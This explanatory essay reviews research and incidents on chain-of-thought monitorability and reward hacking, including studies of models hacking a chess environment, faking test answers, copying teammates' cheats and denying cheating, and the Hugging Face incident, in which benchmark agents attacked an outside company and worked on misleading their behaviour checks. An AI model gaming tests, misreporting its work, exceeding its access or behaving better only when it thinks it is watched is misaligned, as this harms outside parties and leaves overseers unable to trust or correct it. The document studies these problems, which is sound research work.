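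Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, welcomed OpenAI's recommendation against strong pressure on the reasoning but doubted that competing companies would follow it. He predicted that more RL would turn the reasoning into an efficient, alien language, and that companies would find that models perform better when they can think without words. Companies would then have to give up readable reasoning, fall behind, or agree among themselves to keep it, and he expected most to give it up. Mowshowitz was less sure that the technology would go that way, and he argued that even a selfish company should be willing to give up a lot for models it can trust. That may hold when customers notice unreliability quickly, but it is less convincing for rare failures that harm other people.

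Korbak treats Baker's result as evidence for one of four threats to monitorability, direct pressure to make reasoning look good. The others are reasoning that drifts away from plain English, indirect pressure from other parts of training, and new types of network that think without writing. He considers the last probably the most worrying. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, an earlier position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) on which Baker was a senior author, called monitoring a model's chain of thought a "new and fragile opportunity". It asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

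*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, December 2026) is the most direct challenge to a blanket ban. It proposes an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. The paper measures this by mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no and its reasoning always settles which, the reasoning carries one bit of information about the answer. The training doesn't involve a monitor, so it doesn't reward the model for fooling one.

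They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor in different ways, one because it was trained against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. This is good evidence that some training on reasoning can help, and it counts against the strictest form of Mowshowitz's rule. But reasoning can predict an answer well without revealing why the model chose it, so a high score on this measure would not by itself rule out a hidden motive.

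### Reasoning is getting harder to monitor

Baker had warned about scale as well as penalties. In the abstract of his 2025 talk, *The Importance and Fragility of CoT Monitorability*, he called monitoring highly effective but suggested that it might prove fragile as developers scale up models and improve algorithms. In March 2026, OpenAI still found its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor and reported that the models struggled to control it.

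TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports a dispute that had arisen by September over GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that it seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting. Researchers from Redwood Research and OpenAI had been among the roughly forty people who wrote the 2025 position paper.

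In *An Alien Mind*, published a few days later, Pachocki confirmed the general trend. OpenAI's evaluations, he wrote, showed that its ability to rely on monitoring the chain of thought was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes:

- Models now mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line around the reasoning they want to leave alone.
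- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, has made models much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

Pachocki hopes to counter the decline partly by combining this kind of monitoring with monitors that read a network's internal activity. OpenAI's system card for Astra, as Mowshowitz quotes it in *Astra is hard to monitor*, calls the model's underlying alignment the main way to avoid harm and monitoring an additional layer of protection. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks OpenAI plays down how much monitorability it has lost. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute see a similar trend in the institute's own tests of frontier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable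 are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) traces the decline in monitorability to particular stages of development. The researchers studied two stand-ins for monitorability: how much a model can do without writing its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Models could do more without written reasoning after some changes to their architecture, and when they had lower perplexity (better text prediction) after pretraining. RL and training on text written by other models could increase their control over what they write. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

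The link with perplexity may be the hardest to escape. A company can decide not to penalise its models' thoughts, but it can't give up better prediction, the purpose of pretraining, without also giving up capability. LessWrong user draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence for the link and urges all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

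## Do stronger optimisers find more loopholes?

Losing readable reasoning would matter less if more capable models cheated less. Results on this differ between studies, partly because a cheating rate combines three factors: how many tasks contain a loophole, how often the model finds it, and how often the model uses what it finds.

cheating rate = share of tasks with a loophole × chance of finding it × chance of using it

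As an invented example, suppose 30 percent of tasks contain a loophole. A weak model finds 20 percent of the loopholes and uses 90 percent of those it finds, so it cheats on 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 5.4 percent of tasks. A strong model finds 90 percent of the loopholes but uses only 10 percent of those, so it cheats on 2.7 percent of tasks.

The strong model cheats half as often as the weak one, but it finds a loophole in 27 percent of tasks, compared with 6 percent for the weak model. If it exploited the loopholes it found at the same rate as the weak model, it would cheat in 24.3 percent of tasks. The weak model would cheat in at most 6 percent of tasks, even if it exploited every loophole it found.

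In hide-and-seek, only the second factor really varied, because every game had the same flaw and the agents knew nothing about what the designers wanted. A language model can understand that its user would object, so the third factor matters much more.

### The 2022 scaling studies

Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested the effect of capability directly in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built four simulated environments with flawed rewards and trained agents of varying strength in them. In one, an agent controlled a car merging onto a busy highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, but those with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp because merging would have slowed the many cars already on the highway. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time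 because the stopped car never completed its journey.

More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some environments the change was abrupt, which makes it harder to extrapolate from smaller systems. As in hide-and-seek, the flaw was always present and nothing discouraged the agents from exploiting it, so the study mainly measured their ability to find it.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied reward models, the networks that predict which answers people prefer, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxies to imitate it, so they could measure the true score exactly. One of their methods was to generate many answers and keep the one that the proxy scored highest. The gold score then followed the curve

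gold score = d(α - βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to zero when d is 10, although the proxy score is still rising.

Larger reward models held up better under this pressure. When the model being optimised had 6 billion parameters, it gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but it did not over-optimise more. The answer therefore depends on what "stronger" means. Searching harder against a fixed proxy eventually did damage, but optimising a larger model did not make that damage worse.

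### Cheating when honest work fails

Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, told language models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess engine they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) gives the revised figures from Palisade's paper. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88 percent of its runs and never won a normal game. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36 percent of its 123 runs.

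Every run offered the same loophole, so the rates must differ because of how often the models found it, how often they used it once they had found it, or both. The rates alone don't show which. The models also had no honest way to do what they were told, so the result is weak evidence of how they behave on tasks they can complete.

Other evidence suggests that models knew their cheating was unwanted. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that models exploited bugs in scoring code despite showing that they knew users would not want this. They also disavowed cheating when asked about it.

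Changing the instructions is one way to isolate a model's use of loopholes, because it neither fixes the task nor makes the model less able. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) describes a test of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models cheated in 33.0 percent of attempts with ordinary instructions, and in 8.5 percent when given a detailed list of forbidden behaviour and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. Most of that fall presumably reflects less willingness to cheat. But four models cheated more under the stricter prompt, and some of the remaining cheating moved from web searches to probing the test infrastructure.

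### Why comparisons between models conflict

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often. A report from the coding company Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks with tests that honest work cannot pass, more capable models also generally cheated more, except among Claude models. On SpecBench, which uses long coding projects, more capable models cheated less.

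These comparisons don't isolate capability, because the models also differ in other ways, including how their developers trained them to behave. Task difficulty matters too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. According to Rogero, a key finding was that models that don't cheat on the standard tasks may start cheating again on harder versions.

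Differences in the tasks could explain much of the disagreement over whether stronger optimisers find more loopholes. On a fixed set of tasks, a more capable model can do more of them honestly, so it has less incentive to cheat. But people give more capable models harder work, often with more tools and wider access, which can restore the incentive and add loopholes.

### Does training make models more willing?

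A cleaner comparison uses one model at different points in its training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this with o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They compared four versions saved during a capabilities-focused RL run with no safety training, to find out how far the model's behaviour depended on what it believed its grader would reward.

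Usually nobody can tell, because a model that follows the grader and a model that follows its developers act alike whenever the two want the same thing. So the team gave the model false beliefs that set them against each other. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader prefers, say, double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The basic measure is

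gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them - rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The two preferences must conflict, because in early trials, models that learned only one party's preference tended to assume that the others shared it.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Gaps within pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

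The team then replaced quotation marks with honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL training | 87% | 9% |

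The late version was more honest than the early one when it expected honesty to be rewarded. RL had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it expected the grader to reward.

This is evidence about using loopholes rather than finding them, because the researchers gave the model its belief about what would score well. It supports Baker's view that rewarding the wrong thing causes misbehaviour, and is also evidence that RL can make a model look for whatever its grader rewards. Released models go through safety training, so these percentages don't describe the o3 that people used.

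Bronson Schoen, a co-author, argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* that models seem to have a rough idea of a grader to satisfy, even after training. He doubts that current models are secretly working towards lasting goals, but notes that a model with such a goal could look just like one gaming a test.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The third factor can also change without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents working on programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Agents could submit correct code anyway, report the test, or violate their instructions by writing code that faked the expected answer.

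Working alone, 7 percent of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94 percent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat did the same, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. One experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
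| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

The older gpt-4.1 cheated the least of the models before it saw an example of cheating, but afterwards it cheated far more than gpt-5.6-terra. A ranking of models by cheating rate can therefore depend on what their teammates have done.

A teammate's cheat shows an agent a loophole it might not have found and also suggests that using it is allowed. Vaid's experiments partly separate these two effects. Showing lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Permission clearly mattered. When lone agents saw no cheat but were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Telling agents that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent, so most still copied it.

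Catching a cheat did not reliably stop agents from cheating after they saw it, either. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the record, nearly always marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 30 percent of agents were cheating after three further rounds if the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12 percent if they posted warnings. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

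Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat. This is unusually good evidence that the model rarely uses such cheats, because it had identified the problem and knew a cheat that worked. But Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and tested only one kind of task, so the work doesn't show how often such outbreaks start in ordinary use.

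### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company outside the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a Redwood Research employee, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

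METR attributes the behaviour to the agents' pursuit of a passing score. Many of them had received tasks that, by mistake, were impossible to complete as intended. They looked for a general way to pass, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. They took part in the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment. Some agents also worked on ways to mislead the checks on their behaviour.

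OpenAI gave a similar but broader explanation. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of its report in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, OpenAI treated reward hacking as a common problem and said that persistence, though valuable, can amplify misalignment. It also said that communication between agents can create risk, though it is not a problem in itself, and that the guardrails on its released products would have caught the attack. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI mistook a deeper problem for a mostly ordinary engineering one.

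All three factors were high here: the tasks could only be passed by cheating, the agents kept searching, and they used what they found. Working together also raises the chance of finding a flaw. If each agent has a 1 percent chance of finding one, the chance that at least one of 100 agents searching independently will succeed is 1 - 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, and that agent can then tell all the others in one message.

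Training may have already raised the third factor. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models had exploited an internal system for more than two months while their training continued, which could reward the habit. He writes that OpenAI did not know until early July. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI disclosed in its report that one of its teams had seen agents using a message board in late May and decided not to interfere.

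### Falling rates in late 2026

Some of the newest models cheat much less in tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, gives a cheating rate of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Newer models also cheated less than older ones in the same family. The rate fell from 14.1 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 percent for Opus 5.5, and from 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash to between 8.0 and 19.5 percent for the Gemini 4 models.

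The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. Finding that shortcut takes little skill, so very capable models with low scores probably use such shortcuts less often rather than failing to find them. The rates are uncertain (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent), but the difference between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large to be noise.

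Harder tests in July had been less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute asked five models to find hidden strings in simulated computer systems while following set rules, and all five tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports 12.6 percent for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. These rates can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's because the tasks and definitions differ.

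A lower measured rate can also mean that a test misses more cheating. Suppose two models both cheat on 10 percent of tasks, and a checker catches 90 percent of the older model's cheating but only 30 percent of the newer one's. The measured rate falls from 9 to 3 percent with no change in behaviour. Asking the models doesn't solve this, because Axios reports that they often failed to admit cheating when questioned in the UK tests.

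Results from Fable 5.2 give a reason for caution. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that the model cheated in 34 percent of runs in one test environment, but in only 7 percent when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating at first looked like grader errors, because the model had described its solutions falsely.

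peralice calls these results very tentative, and the test was deliberately tempting. On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 still cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5, although the two tied in Gray Swan's. The drop from 34 to 7 percent shows that this model's use of a loophole can depend on whether it thinks it is being tested. For such a model, a low score in a recognisable test is weak evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.
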